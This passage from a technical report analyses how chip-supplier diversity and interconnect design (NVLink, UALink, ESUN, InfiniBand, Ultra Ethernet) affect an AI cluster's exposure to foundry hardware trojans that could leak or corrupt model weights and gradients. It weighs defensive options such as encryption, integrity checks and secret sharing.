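Whether diversity helps depends on whether the operator needs only one supplier to be honest or all of them. The table applies the same illustrative numbers to four kinds of harm.

| Harm | Compromised foundries needed | One foundry | Three independent foundries | Three with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking weights that every vendor pool holds | Any one | 5% | 14.3% | 12.4% |
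| Corrupting a gradient sum to which every pool contributes | Any one | 5% | 14.3% | 12.4% |
| Corrupting a result decided by a vote of three foundries' chips | Any two | 5% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Stopping every pool | All three | 5% | 0.0125% | 1.0% |

A vendor pool is a part of the cluster whose accelerators all come from one vendor. The table assumes that each pool uses a different foundry, and the last row also assumes that an uncompromised pool can keep running without the others. If every pool has to wait for the others, one compromised foundry can stop the whole cluster, and the chance of that is again 14.3%.

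Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the same difference with the internet's root name servers, the machines at the top of the system that translates site names into network addresses. There were 13, and any one could keep the service running, so an attacker had to disable all of them to stop it. But if damage to one server could subtly corrupt the whole set, an intruder would need to breach only one, and more servers would give the intruder more places to try.

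*Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) works out this trade-off for supply-chain attacks. It models an industrial motor that exchanges encrypted messages with its controller over three channels. The equipment acts on what the majority of channels report, so an attacker must break two channels to send false commands but only one to read the messages. The designer picks encryption products at random from those on the market, without knowing which have a fatal flaw.

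Suppose one of five products on the market is flawed. If the designer uses one product for all three channels, there is a 20% chance that an attacker can both read the messages and take control. Using three different products makes a takeover impossible, since only one of them can be flawed, but raises the chance of a leak to 60%. Using two products is worse than using one, because the chance of a leak rises to 40% while the chance of a takeover stays at 20%. One of the two products must run two of the channels, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in that product controls the vote. An operator that buys from two foundries and relies on a majority of three could make the same mistake.

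Gashi and colleagues also calculated when three products are worth having. If few products on the market are flawed, a takeover has to be more than about twice as harmful as a leak. If three of seven are flawed, it has to be more than eight times as harmful, and if half or more are flawed, diversity is never worthwhile. In the table, going from one foundry to three independent ones adds 9.3 percentage points to the chance of leaked weights and takes 5.0 points off the chance that every pool stops. By the same kind of calculation, if those were the only two harms, an operator would benefit only if a complete stoppage were at least 1.9 times as harmful as a leak. A company that fears theft more than downtime might reasonably stay with one foundry.

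With only two foundries, the operator can compare results but cannot use a majority vote to tell which is wrong. If it halts the run at every disagreement, at p = 5% there is a 9.75% chance that at least one foundry's chips could force a halt, but only a 0.25% chance that both foundries are compromised and their chips could produce the same wrong answer. *ResiLogic* (2024) applies redundancy inside the chip, using deliberately different copies of a circuit and a majority vote on their outputs. But if a single foundry makes the whole chip, it makes all the copies and the voting circuit.

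### Myst: keeping a secret with one honest chip

Secrets are harder to protect through supplier diversity, because each extra component that holds a secret could leak it. In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) describe Myst, a device they built that avoids this problem for cryptographic keys. It stays secure as long as at least one chip in each group is uncompromised, even if nobody knows which one.

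The prototype is a circuit board with 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, with each chip in a group coming from a different manufacturer. Each chip only ever holds a share of a key, which is a random-looking number, and the shares add up to the key. For example, the secret 17 could be split into 42, 88 and 87, which add up to 217, or 17 once the hundreds are dropped. Someone who knows two of the shares learns nothing about the secret, because the third could make the total any number from 0 to 99.

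The chips also create the key without assembling it. Each chip picks a random share, computes a matching public value, and sends the others a hash of that value, which commits the chip to the value without revealing it. The chips wait until all the hashes have arrived before they reveal their public values and add them to form the group's public key. This order prevents a malicious chip from seeing the others' values first and then choosing its own so that the result is a key it knows.

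To decrypt a message, each chip applies its share of the key to part of the message and returns a partial result. The computer that asked for the decryption then adds the partial results together. Signing works similarly. Both work because applying each share and adding the results gives the same answer as applying the whole key.

Mavroudis and colleagues give the security of a group of k chips as

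Pr[secure] = 1 − Pr[error]ᵏ,

where an "error" can be an honest fault or a trojan. This is the formula for total compromise subtracted from one, so three chips with a 5% risk each would give 99.9875%. They say there is no commonly accepted way to work out the error probability, and that buyers of ready-made chips have little information to go on. The formula also needs supply chains that do not cross. A 1% common cause would reduce the result to about 99%.

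Decryption took about 119 milliseconds and signing about 517. Both took less than 1% longer than on a single chip, because the chips work at the same time. Creating a key requires more messages between the chips, and each additional chip added about 90 milliseconds. With all 40 groups in use, the board completed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second.

Myst protects secrets better than it protects availability. The prototype needs all three chips in a group to respond, so one unresponsive chip can stop its group. A malicious manufacturer could stop all 40 groups, because its chips are in every one. If any two of the three chips could complete an operation, a group would survive one stopped chip, but two colluding chips could recover the key. Mavroudis and colleagues chose secrecy, arguing that chips that stop working are easier to notice and replace than chips that leak secrets.

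Ordinary training has no such protection, because accelerators compute on readable weights, activations and gradients. If data-parallel copies of the model run on chips from three foundries, each foundry's chips can read all the weights. Mavroudis and colleagues similarly criticize earlier designs that repeated the same computation on different makers' processors, because the repetition does nothing to keep the data confidential.

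Splitting the weights into shares would work for one matrix multiplication. If the weight matrix W is the sum of shares W₁, W₂ and W₃, then Wx = W₁x + W₂x + W₃x, and three chips could compute one term each. But every share is as large as W, so the cluster would need three times the memory and arithmetic. A chip that saw enough inputs x and outputs Wx could solve for W, so the activations would have to stay hidden too. Between multiplications, a neural network applies functions for which f(a + b) does not equal f(a) + f(b), so the chips cannot work on their shares separately and add the results. Cryptographers have protocols for these steps, but the protocols require the chips to exchange extra messages throughout the calculation. Myst uses tiny keys and performs few operations, whereas a frontier model has an enormous number of weights and uses them at every training step.

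### Testing independence with 27 programs

There are no data on whether foundries are compromised independently, but software engineers have tested a similar assumption. In N-version programming, several people or teams write separate programs to the same specification, and the system runs all of them and follows the majority. Engineers hoped that separate authors would make mistakes independently. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports new interest in it now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

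The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's 1986 *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

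Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right in more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 cases. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

About half of the 45 faults were in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults identified in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so using two universities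 did not prevent them. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others, and people working alone made mistakes in the same places.

Knight and Leveson warned that they had tested only one application, with short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and that their result did not mean N-version programming was useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misrepresenting it. Littlewood and Strigini, reviewing such experiments, conclude that multi-version systems were on average much more reliable than single versions, but much less reliable than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

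A trojan is not a programming mistake, so the tenfold gap can't be used to estimate the size of the effect among foundries. But the gap is a good reason to distrust a figure like 0.0125%, which comes entirely from multiplying small probabilities. Checking such a figure by experiment would be very difficult. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software.

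### When someone chooses the fault

Accidental faults in different vendors' chips would rarely appear in the same hour, but an attacker who has put trojans in several vendors' chips could set them all to trigger on the same date. An attacker can also study the operator's purchases and choose which foundry to approach, so a foundry's p may rise when a valuable customer starts buying from it.

Littlewood and Strigini use a formula that shows how the attacker's identity can link otherwise separate suppliers. They apply it to two intrusion detectors that might both miss an attack, but it works equally well for two foundries. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the chances that an attacker of type x compromises foundry A and foundry B, and let Q_A and Q_B be their averages over all types of attacker. If the two compromises are independent for any given attacker, then

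P(both) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the attackers who are dangerous to A are also dangerous to B. Suppose three foundries have no supplier in common, and the operator is equally likely to face a weak attacker, with a 1% chance of compromising each foundry, or a strong one, with a 9% chance. Each foundry's average risk is still 5%. But the chance that all three are compromised is the average of 0.01³ and 0.09³, about 0.037%, which is nearly three times what it would be if the compromises were independent.

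The covariance can also be negative, which is better than independence. Suppose two foundries are in rival countries, and an operator will face just one of the two governments, with equal probability. Each government has a 10% chance of compromising the foundry on its own territory and no chance of compromising the other. Each foundry again has an average risk of 5%, but the chance that both are compromised is zero, compared with 0.25% if the risks were independent. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for deliberately choosing components with different weaknesses. For a buyer worried about governments, the location and ownership of a second foundry may therefore matter more than adding a third.

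An attacker's limited resources also help the operator. In another part of their study, Gashi and colleagues considered an attacker who searches for encryption keys and can spend each unit of effort on only one channel. For a 20% chance of success, finding two different keys takes more than three times as much effort as finding one, and for a 2% chance it takes ten times as much. These multiples do not apply to foundries, because infiltrating one is not like trying keys from a list. But an attacker who wants to stop every pool must spend effort infiltrating every foundry, including the best defended, while one who wants the weights needs to infiltrate only the easiest.

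## Links between accelerators in a rack: NVLink, UALink and Ethernet

An operator can use a second foundry's chips only if they connect to the rest of the cluster. Inside a rack, the scale-up links determine which accelerators and switches work together. Nvidia's racks use its own link, NVLink. Nvidia's rivals first backed an open alternative, UALink, and are now moving towards Ethernet.

### Using another chip's memory

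A scale-up link lets an accelerator use a neighbour's memory almost as if it were its own, whereas a program on an ordinary network has to send a message to another machine and wait for the data. A load reads a value from an address in the other chip's memory, and a store writes one there. An atomic operation reads a value, changes it and writes it back in one indivisible step. If two accelerators each add 1 to the same remote counter at the same moment, atomic additions guarantee that the counter rises by 2. With separate reads and writes, one addition could overwrite the other.

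Tensor parallelism needs fast links because the accelerators have to add up their partial results before the calculation can continue. If eight accelerators share a layer that outputs 8,192 numbers for each of 8,192 tokens, at two bytes per number, the output is 134 MB. In a ring all-reduce, each of n accelerators sends 2(n − 1)/n times the data, here about 235 MB. Sending this takes 0.13 milliseconds at 1.8 TB/s in each direction, the speed of Nvidia's newest link, and 2.35 milliseconds through a single 800-gigabit NIC. If the model does this four times in each of 100 layers, the total is about 0.05 seconds over the scale-up link and 0.94 seconds through the NIC, and the accelerators would spend much of the extra time idle.

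With expert parallelism, every accelerator instead sends data to many others at once. According to Nvidia, in both training and inference, a slow link can cancel the benefit of spreading experts across accelerators.

### NVLink and its switch chips

The sixth generation of NVLink connects the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. Each GPU can exchange 3.6 TB/s with the others, counting both directions. About 5,000 cables connect the GPUs to trays of NVLink switch chips (NVSwitch), which let any GPU reach any other at the same speed. Nvidia plans to extend this scale-up domain to as many as 1,152 GPUs.

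Nvidia gives a capacity of 28.8 TB/s for a tray of four switch chips and 260 TB/s for the rack, which implies nine trays and 36 chips. If the GPUs spread their traffic evenly across these chips, one altered chip would carry about 3% of it, but a trojan added by altering the photomasks would be in all 36.

Nvidia claims that NVLink has a third of the latency of off-the-shelf Ethernet, and that large models generate text up to 2.3 times as fast with NVLink. Nvidia made these comparisons itself, and one of the models was simulated.

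Another company's accelerator cannot plug into this NVLink rack without circuits that produce NVLink's packets and follow its rules for addresses, ordering and error recovery, and Nvidia controls the protocol. The software that runs the rack would also have to recognise the chip. In March 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI formed a group to standardise optical links inside racks, but a common cable would not remove these requirements. Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Broadcom, and Nvidia join hyperscalers to define optical scale-up interconnect* explains that everyone would use the same fibre, but Nvidia would still run NVLink over it and AMD would run UALink.

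### What NVLink Fusion offers other chip designers

Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion in May 2025 as a way for other companies' chips to use NVLink. Slides by Nvidia (2025) show a translation block that connects a custom accelerator's internal wiring to NVLink ports. The accelerator's designer can let only the chip's data-copying engines reach other accelerators' memory, or let its processing cores reach it too.

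According to the analyst firm ABI Research, Nvidia licenses the circuit design only for NVLink-C2C, a slower version, and not for NVLink 5, the fastest version at the time. A partner that wants the faster link would presumably have to get that part of its chip from Nvidia. ServerNews lists Arm, AWS, Fujitsu, Intel, Marvell, MediaTek and SiFive among the companies that have signed agreements.

Nvidia still supplies the switch chips. An operator could one day fill a Fusion rack with Amazon's accelerators, for instance, but Nvidia's switches would still carry all their traffic. The accelerators would also share NVLink circuitry with Nvidia's GPUs, which is another possible common cause.

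### UALink 1.0, layer by layer

AMD, Intel, Google, Microsoft and several other companies introduced UALink (Ultra Accelerator Link) in May 2024 as an open standard for the same job. The UALink Consortium (2025) announced the first specification on 8 April 2025. The technical details come mainly from *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* by Kalyanasundharam (2025), who works at AMD and co-chairs the consortium's technical task force.

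In UALink, a store from one accelerator to another passes through four layers. The protocol layer turns it into a write request with an address and the destination's identifier. Identifiers have 10 bits, so one UALink system can connect at most 1,024 accelerators.

The transaction layer compresses addresses and packs requests and replies into 64-byte units called flits. In Kalyanasundharam's example, five 256-byte writes and five replies fill 21 flits, 20 of which hold data, for an efficiency of 95.2%.

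The data link layer combines these flits into a 640-byte unit, of which 12 bytes are headers and a checksum. If the checksum does not match at the receiver, the sender resends the unit.

The physical layer uses ordinary Ethernet signalling with small changes to reduce delay. It adds error-correcting data that enlarges each unit from 640 to 680 bytes, so a lane must run at 212.5 gigabits per second to deliver 200. Four lanes deliver 800 gigabits per second in each direction.

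The specification's targets are cables shorter than 4 metres, at most four racks, and a round trip under a microsecond. In practice, switch size limits a system to fewer than 1,024 accelerators, because every accelerator must connect directly to every switch. Kurtis Bowman of AMD, who chairs the consortium, said in Converge Digest's *Q&A* (2026) that current switch designs have 256 to 512 lanes. With two lanes per connection, that allows 128 to 256 accelerators.

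An operator can divide the system into virtual pods, groups of accelerators that cannot communicate with other groups. *UALink 200G 1.0 Specification Overview* (Onufryk, Kalyanasundharam and Petersen, 2025) says that an error in one virtual pod does not affect the others. However, an error inside a switch may affect the whole system and force the operator to restart the job. A trojan that stopped the switches could therefore affect more than one virtual pod.

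UALink also has an optional encryption feature, UALinkSec. It is meant for attackers with physical access, who might insert a device into a link, and for cloud customers who do not trust the provider or each other. The same feature helps against a compromised switch. In Kalyanasundharam's description, the sending accelerator encrypts the data and the receiving one decrypts it, so the switch between them handles only encrypted contents. (A later article from Synopsys, a member of the consortium, describes the first version as encrypting each link separately, which would let the switch read the data. The consortium's own paper is the better authority.)

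Encryption alone does not stop a switch from changing the data, and UALinkSec makes its integrity check optional. SemiWiki reports that Synopsys's implementation uses AES-GCM, which encrypts by combining each bit of data with a bit of a secret stream. If a switch flips one bit of the encrypted data, the same bit flips in the decrypted number, so the switch can corrupt the number without being able to read it. The data link layer's checksum does not catch the change, because the switch computes a new checksum for the next cable. An operator worried about foundry trojans should therefore turn on the integrity check as well as encryption, although the switch could still delay or drop data.

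### Version 2.0 and the wait for hardware

The consortium released UALink 2.0 on 7 April 2026, keeping the speed at 200 gigabits per second per lane. The largest addition was in-network reduction, which lets the switch sum data for the accelerators. The consortium moved the two lower layers into a separate specification so that engineers can raise the speed later without changing the rest. Other new documents cover management and chiplets, which are small dies that a designer can buy and place beside its own in one package. A chiplet could give an accelerator UALink ports without a redesign of the main die, but it would add another supplier to the package.

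Shukla (2026) adds in *Four Ways UALink 2.0 Advances AI Scale Up* that each virtual pod now has its own encryption keys, which the system can replace during a long training run. Traffic can also take several paths, and new failure-handling rules should keep one fault from bringing down the whole system.

UALink 2.0 came out before any hardware for version 1.0. Bowman told The Register, according to ServerNews, that he expected version 1.0 chips to reach laboratories in the second half of 2026 and go on sale in 2027. He conceded that neither version would fully match Nvidia's NVLink but hoped that version 3.0 would.

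Astera Labs (2026), a maker of connectivity chips, announced in May that it was shipping a 320-lane scale-up switch that gives accelerators load and store access and can sum data itself. The company calls the switch open, but that does not make it a UALink switch. Bowman's timetable put UALink switches in 2027.

### The move to Ethernet

The delay affected buyers of AMD's first rack-scale system, Helios, which holds 72 Instinct MI455X accelerators. Several of AMD's partners exhibited it at the Computex trade show in Taipei in 2026. All the units there used UALink over Ethernet, which sends UALink's memory requests through Ethernet switches. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (2026) suggests this was because native UALink switches were not ready and AMD's customers had yet to test them. Ethernet switches and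 cables were already in use in data centres worldwide.

Helios has a total scale-up bandwidth of 260 TB/s, the same as Nvidia's rack. Tom's Hardware warns that Ethernet may still be slower in practice, because it was not built for scale-up and can add delay and extra data to each packet. As far as the sources here show, nobody has yet published an independent comparison of the two racks in training. AMD planned a version with native UALink, but had little time to sell one because its next generation of accelerators was due within a year.

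On 1 December 2026, Marvell ended development of native UALink switches. Its chief executive, Matt Murphy, told investors that the company's leading customers had chosen Ethernet and that "there is no longer a market for dedicated UAL switches". Tom's Hardware's *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (2026) reports that Marvell has moved the UALink team to other work and will help affected customers switch to UALink over Ethernet. Seven weeks before the cancellation, Marvell (2026) had announced a retimer (a chip that cleans up the signal on a long link) that supports both UALink and Ethernet.

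Marvell's decision matters more than an ordinary switch maker's would because Marvell also designs accelerators for cloud companies and offers its own networking chips with them. Broadcom and Cisco have never supported native UALink switches, according to Tom's Hardware, so Astera Labs is now the only prominent independent company building them. Astera's shares fell about 13% the next day. *Astera Labs Aktie* (2026), a German investor article, also attributes the fall to planned share sales by the chairman's trusts, so the drop does not reflect UALink's prospects alone.

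Two news searches found no reply to Murphy from the UALink Consortium, AMD or Astera Labs. AMD and Astera Labs had endorsed version 2.0 in the UALink Consortium's *Statement of Support for the UALink 2.0 Specification* (2026), but that was in April, eight months before Marvell's announcement. Bowman had also argued in April that an Ethernet switch needs three to four times as much silicon as a UALink switch and therefore uses more power. Murphy's remarks are about what customers are buying and do not dispute this. Marvell also has a reason to favour Ethernet, since it can sell similar chips for use inside racks and between them.

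### ESUN, a common Ethernet for racks

Ethernet for links within a rack began as several separate efforts. APNIC (2025) reported in June that Broadcom had released its own specification, Scale-Up Ethernet, and wanted it standardised by the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware. The project started ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking) in October 2025.

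ESUN covers the parts of Ethernet that a rack needs for low-latency, lossless data transfer, including flow control (which stops a sender from overwhelming a receiver) and reliable delivery. It does not require a particular protocol for loads, stores and atomic operations, so AMD could run UALink's memory requests over an ESUN switch while another vendor used a different protocol.

ESUN's backers include AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Marvell and Nvidia, so it has support from companies on both sides of the contest between NVLink and UALink. ServerNews also lists Arm, d-Matrix and Qualcomm, and reports an early product design based on ESUN. The network equipment maker Arista announced its Etherlink SU-144 architecture in October 2026. It would connect up to 144 accelerators in a rack and 1,024 across several racks. Marvell expects its first revenue from Ethernet scale-up switches as early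 as 2027.

### What an operator can actually mix

Vendors may call a link "open" because it lets the operator choose who makes the switches, choose whose accelerators fill the rack, or put different vendors' accelerators in the same rack. The table compares the links as of early December 2026.

| Link | Choice of switch maker | Choice of accelerator for a whole rack | Unlike accelerators in one rack |
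|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | No, Nvidia only | Nvidia GPUs in shipped racks; other chips planned through Fusion | No known product |
| Native UALink | Permitted, but no confirmed product | Permitted, but no confirmed product | Claimed, but no known product |
| UALink over Ethernet | Yes in principle, since several companies make Ethernet switches | AMD only so far, in Helios | No known product |
| ESUN | Planned by several makers | Depends on each accelerator's own protocol | Not guaranteed, even with a shared switch |

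Bowman says UALink lets operators "mix and match" processor, accelerator and switch vendors. That could mean choosing one accelerator vendor for each rack. The consortium's paper describes UALink as linking "homogeneous" accelerators, meaning ones of the same kind. ESUN offers even less assurance that different vendors' accelerators will work together. Two vendors' chips could connect to the same ESUN switch and still be unable to process each other's memory requests.

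The lack of a common scale-up standard may not matter much for protection against foundry trojans. A scale-up link gives each accelerator direct access to its neighbours' memory, so a compromised chip could read or overwrite any memory that the software had opened to it on other chips in the rack. Encryption between accelerators would not help, because the compromised chip would hold the keys for its own connections. An operator that wants separate vendor pools should therefore give each rack one vendor's accelerators and connect the racks over a slower network. AMD's Helios and Nvidia's NVL72 already make this possible.

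NVLink requires a buyer to accept Nvidia's switch chips along with its GPUs, whereas the operator of an AMD rack that uses Ethernet could in principle choose switches from a company that uses a different foundry from AMD's. But Broadcom's and Marvell's switch chips probably come from TSMC, as AMD's accelerators do, so the wider choice of switch makers might not add a second foundry.

### Why a switch that sums gradients has to read them

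In Bowman's example of in-network reduction, a GPU sends one request to the switch instead of requesting data from every other GPU in the group. The switch collects the numbers, adds them and returns the total. It can do the same for partial results in tensor parallelism and for gradients.

In-network reduction roughly halves the traffic. In a ring all-reduce among 72 accelerators, each one sends about 1.97 times (2 × 71/72) the size of its data, whereas with in-network reduction it sends the data once. This is consistent with Astera Labs' claim that its switch makes collective operations up to twice as fast. Bowman gives a gain of 15 to 20% for certain workloads, which is plausible if they spend most of their time on calculations that the switch does not speed up. Nvidia already includes the feature under the name SHARP, and its NVLink 6 switches can perform 130 trillion low-precision operations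 per second across a rack.

The saving conflicts with encryption, because a switch ordinarily has to read the numbers it adds. UALink 2.0 deals with this by treating the switch as a trusted part of the system. Shukla explains that data the switch only forwards stays encrypted, but for a collective operation the switch decrypts the incoming data, processes it and encrypts the result again. The specification also sets out how switches prove their identity and obtain their keys. But a chip altered by a foundry would still pass the identity check, because it would have a genuine identity and valid keys.

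The same conflict arises with NVLink. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* says that a protected mode for the older Hopper GPUs did not encrypt NVLink at all. The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption circuits built into the link, although software support came later than the chip. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026) reports that the Vera Rubin rack encrypts its entire NVLink network. This can protect the cables from eavesdropping, but a switch that adds gradients in the ordinary way must still have them unencrypted.

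In principle, accelerators could hide their gradients from the switch and still let it add them. If two accelerators with gradients g₁ and g₂ share a secret random number r, one can send g₁ + r and the other g₂ − r, and the switch's total is g₁ + g₂. The method is exact for whole numbers of a fixed size. However, accelerators usually exchange gradients in floating-point formats, which keep only a limited number of digits, so adding a large r would round away much of a small gradient. The operator would have to convert the gradients to whole numbers first. Even then, a malicious switch could add an error to the total without knowing the total.

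The accelerators can check for such an error with little extra work. After the switch returns the total G, they generate a shared list of random weights, r. Each accelerator multiplies its gradients by these weights and adds up the products to get one number, r·gᵢ. The accelerators then exchange these numbers over a different network. Their sum should equal r·G, apart from rounding. A large error in G would almost certainly make the two values differ by more than rounding can explain, but the check could miss a small enough error. The switch must not have access to the weights before it returns the total, or it could introduce an error that cancels out in the check.

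An operator can also turn off in-network reduction and keep the data encrypted and integrity-checked between accelerators, so that it no longer has to trust the switches with readable gradients. Each all-reduce would then generate up to twice as much traffic. The accelerators would do the adding themselves, so a compromised accelerator could still corrupt the total.

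## The network between servers: InfiniBand, Spectrum-X and Ultra Ethernet

Operators have more choice of suppliers for the network between racks than for the one inside them, because NICs and switches from different companies already work together over Ethernet. Whether mixing suppliers limits the damage from a foundry trojan depends mainly on which of these chips can read the data.

### Remote direct memory access

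A server with eight 800-gigabit NICs can receive 800 GB of data a second. If its processor had to copy all of that through main memory on the way to the accelerators, each byte would be written once and read once, which would take 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than most servers have. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) avoids this copy by having one NIC read the data directly from an accelerator's memory and the NIC at the other end write it directly into another accelerator's memory.

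The receiving server's software first registers a block of accelerator memory with its NIC, which records the block's location and issues a key for it. The sender gets the address and the key. The sender's software then queues a request for its own NIC that specifies which data to copy, where to copy it and which key to use. That NIC fetches the data, cuts it into packets and sends them. The receiving NIC checks the key, writes the data to the requested address and returns acknowledgements, so neither server's processor handles the data.

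Only the receiving NIC checks whether a write is allowed, so a trojan in the NIC could skip the check. A compromised switch could also forge writes. Packets in InfiniBand and RoCE, the two established RDMA networks, ordinarily carry the memory address and access key unencrypted. The switch could copy the key and send its own data to that address, and the NIC would accept it as genuine.

### Who makes the NICs and switches

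InfiniBand is an open specification from 2000, but Nvidia makes almost all current InfiniBand NICs and switches, having bought the main supplier, Mellanox, in 2020. In practice, therefore, one company designs the whole network of an InfiniBand cluster.

RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) carries InfiniBand's transport protocol, the rules for delivering data reliably, inside ordinary Ethernet packets. StorageReview lists Intel, AMD, Marvell and Nvidia as Broadcom's competitors in Ethernet network cards (NICs) for AI clusters. A buyer can combine these cards with switches from several companies.

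RoCE's weakness is its old transport. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) explains that this transport requires the network to deliver every packet, in order. To avoid losses, a switch whose buffer is filling signals its neighbours to pause sending. The pause also holds up unrelated traffic in the same queue, and the congestion can spread backwards through the network. A compromised switch could deliberately cause the same problems by sending unnecessary pauses.

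Nvidia's Spectrum-X is also Ethernet, and its switches can forward other companies' traffic, but its main advantages depend on pairing Nvidia switches with Nvidia NICs. The switch sends each packet down the least busy path, so packets arrive out of order, and the NIC puts their contents in the right place. The switch also reports how full its queues are so the NIC can adjust its speed. SemiAnalysis reported in June 2025 that Nvidia was shipping far more Spectrum-X than InfiniBand with its Blackwell generation, and that standard Ethernet was still well behind in performance unless a company put significant work into its own version.

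| Network | NIC makers | Switch makers | What needs both from one maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand | Nvidia, in practice | Nvidia, in practice | Everything, in practice |
| RoCE | AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Marvell, Nvidia | Many | Nothing basic, though vendors add their own improvements |
| Spectrum-X | Nvidia | Nvidia | Per-packet routing and congestion control |
| Ultra Ethernet | AMD, Broadcom | Many | Nothing required |

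### How Ultra Ethernet delivers data

AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and four other companies announced the Ultra Ethernet Consortium in July 2023 to write an open standard that would do better than RoCE. The consortium published version 1.0 in June 2025. The latest version in its July 2026 list is 1.0.3.

Version 1.0.3 of the Ultra Ethernet specification adds links with 200 gigabits per second per lane and fixes several faults, including one that affected connections reopened after a lost packet, according to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026). The basic design is unchanged, but conforming products must include the fixes, so a NIC that met version 1.0 may need an update.

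RoCE and InfiniBand NICs set up a connection before two programs can exchange data, and in a very large cluster these connections use a lot of memory. In Ultra Ethernet, the first data packets carry everything the receiver needs to open a connection. The sender numbers its packets from a random starting point and sends at full speed without waiting for a reply. The receiving NIC creates a temporary record of the connection when the first packet arrives and returns the record's identifier with its acknowledgement. The two NICs delete their records when they finish.

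Ultra Ethernet also changes how packets are spread over paths. Ethernet switches usually choose between equally good paths by hashing part of the packet header, which gives the same result for every packet of a transfer. Two large transfers on the same path each get half its bandwidth. The chance that any two transfers share a path is 25% with four paths and 6.25% with 16. Ultra Ethernet puts a number called the entropy value in a field that the switches hash. The NIC changes this number from packet to packet, which spreads one transfer over many paths without requiring the NIC to have information about their routes.

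The simplest NICs cycle through a set of entropy values, typically 256. Better ones avoid values whose packets recently met congestion. Hoefler and colleagues describe a method in which the sender reuses the values that acknowledgements bring back. Values sent on fast paths come back sooner, so those paths receive more packets.

Packets that take different paths arrive out of order. Every Ultra Ethernet packet carries the full memory address where its data belongs, so the NIC can write the data immediately and only has to record which packets have arrived.

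Accepting packets out of order also reduces how much data the sender must resend after a loss. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) gives an example in which a NIC sends packets 333, 334 and 335, and the network loses 333. In the specification's ordered mode, which works much as RoCE does, the receiver discards 334 and 335, and the sender resends all three. In the usual unordered mode, the receiver keeps 334 and 335, and the sender resends only 333.

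The sender must detect a lost packet before it can resend it. A timer is unreliable for this because the packet may only be delayed in a queue. With an optional feature called trimming, a switch that has no room for a packet can cut off its contents and forward the header, which lets the receiver request the packet again immediately. NICs can also infer a loss when the receiver acknowledges later packets from the same path but not an earlier one.

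For congestion control, each sender limits how much unacknowledged data it has in the network. It adjusts this limit using the round-trip time and a mark that switches put on packets when their queues are filling. The sender raises the limit quickly when acknowledgements return quickly and unmarked, and gently when they return slowly but unmarked. It cuts the limit sharply when they return slowly and marked, and leaves it unchanged when they return quickly but marked, because the queue has only begun to build.

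In an optional method, the receiver divides its bandwidth among the senders, for example by giving each of four senders 25%. This works well when the receiver is the bottleneck, but the receiver cannot detect congestion elsewhere in the network.

### What encryption hides from a switch

Ultra Ethernet has an optional encryption layer that runs from NIC to NIC. The sending NIC encrypts each packet's contents with AES-GCM, using a 256-bit key, and adds a 16-byte tag that the receiving NIC uses to detect any change. The tag and the extra header add at least 28 bytes, or about 0.7% of a packet with 4,096 bytes of data.

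Older encryption methods suit AI clusters less well. MACsec encrypts traffic on each cable separately, so every switch has to decrypt the data and encrypt it again. IPsec can protect the whole route but normally needs separate keys for each pair of machines. If 100,000 NICs all communicated with one another, each would have to store keys for the 99,999 others. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* also describes both methods as designed for general-purpose networking.

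Ultra Ethernet instead puts NICs into groups called secure domains. All members of a domain ordinarily share one key, which management software distributes and replaces. Each NIC can derive its own sending key from it. The consortium set the maximum number of packets a key may encrypt at between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵, depending on the security assumptions. A NIC sending 4,096-byte packets at 800 gigabits per second would reach the lower limit in about 5.5 seconds and the upper one in about 17 minutes. To avoid constant key distribution, NICs can derive new keys automatically as a packet counter rises.

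The Ultra Ethernet Consortium treats every switch as untrusted. With encryption on, an altered switch chip cannot read gradients or activations, and the receiving NIC rejects any packet whose contents the chip has changed. The chip also cannot use a stolen RDMA key to write into an accelerator's memory, because it cannot produce a valid authentication tag.

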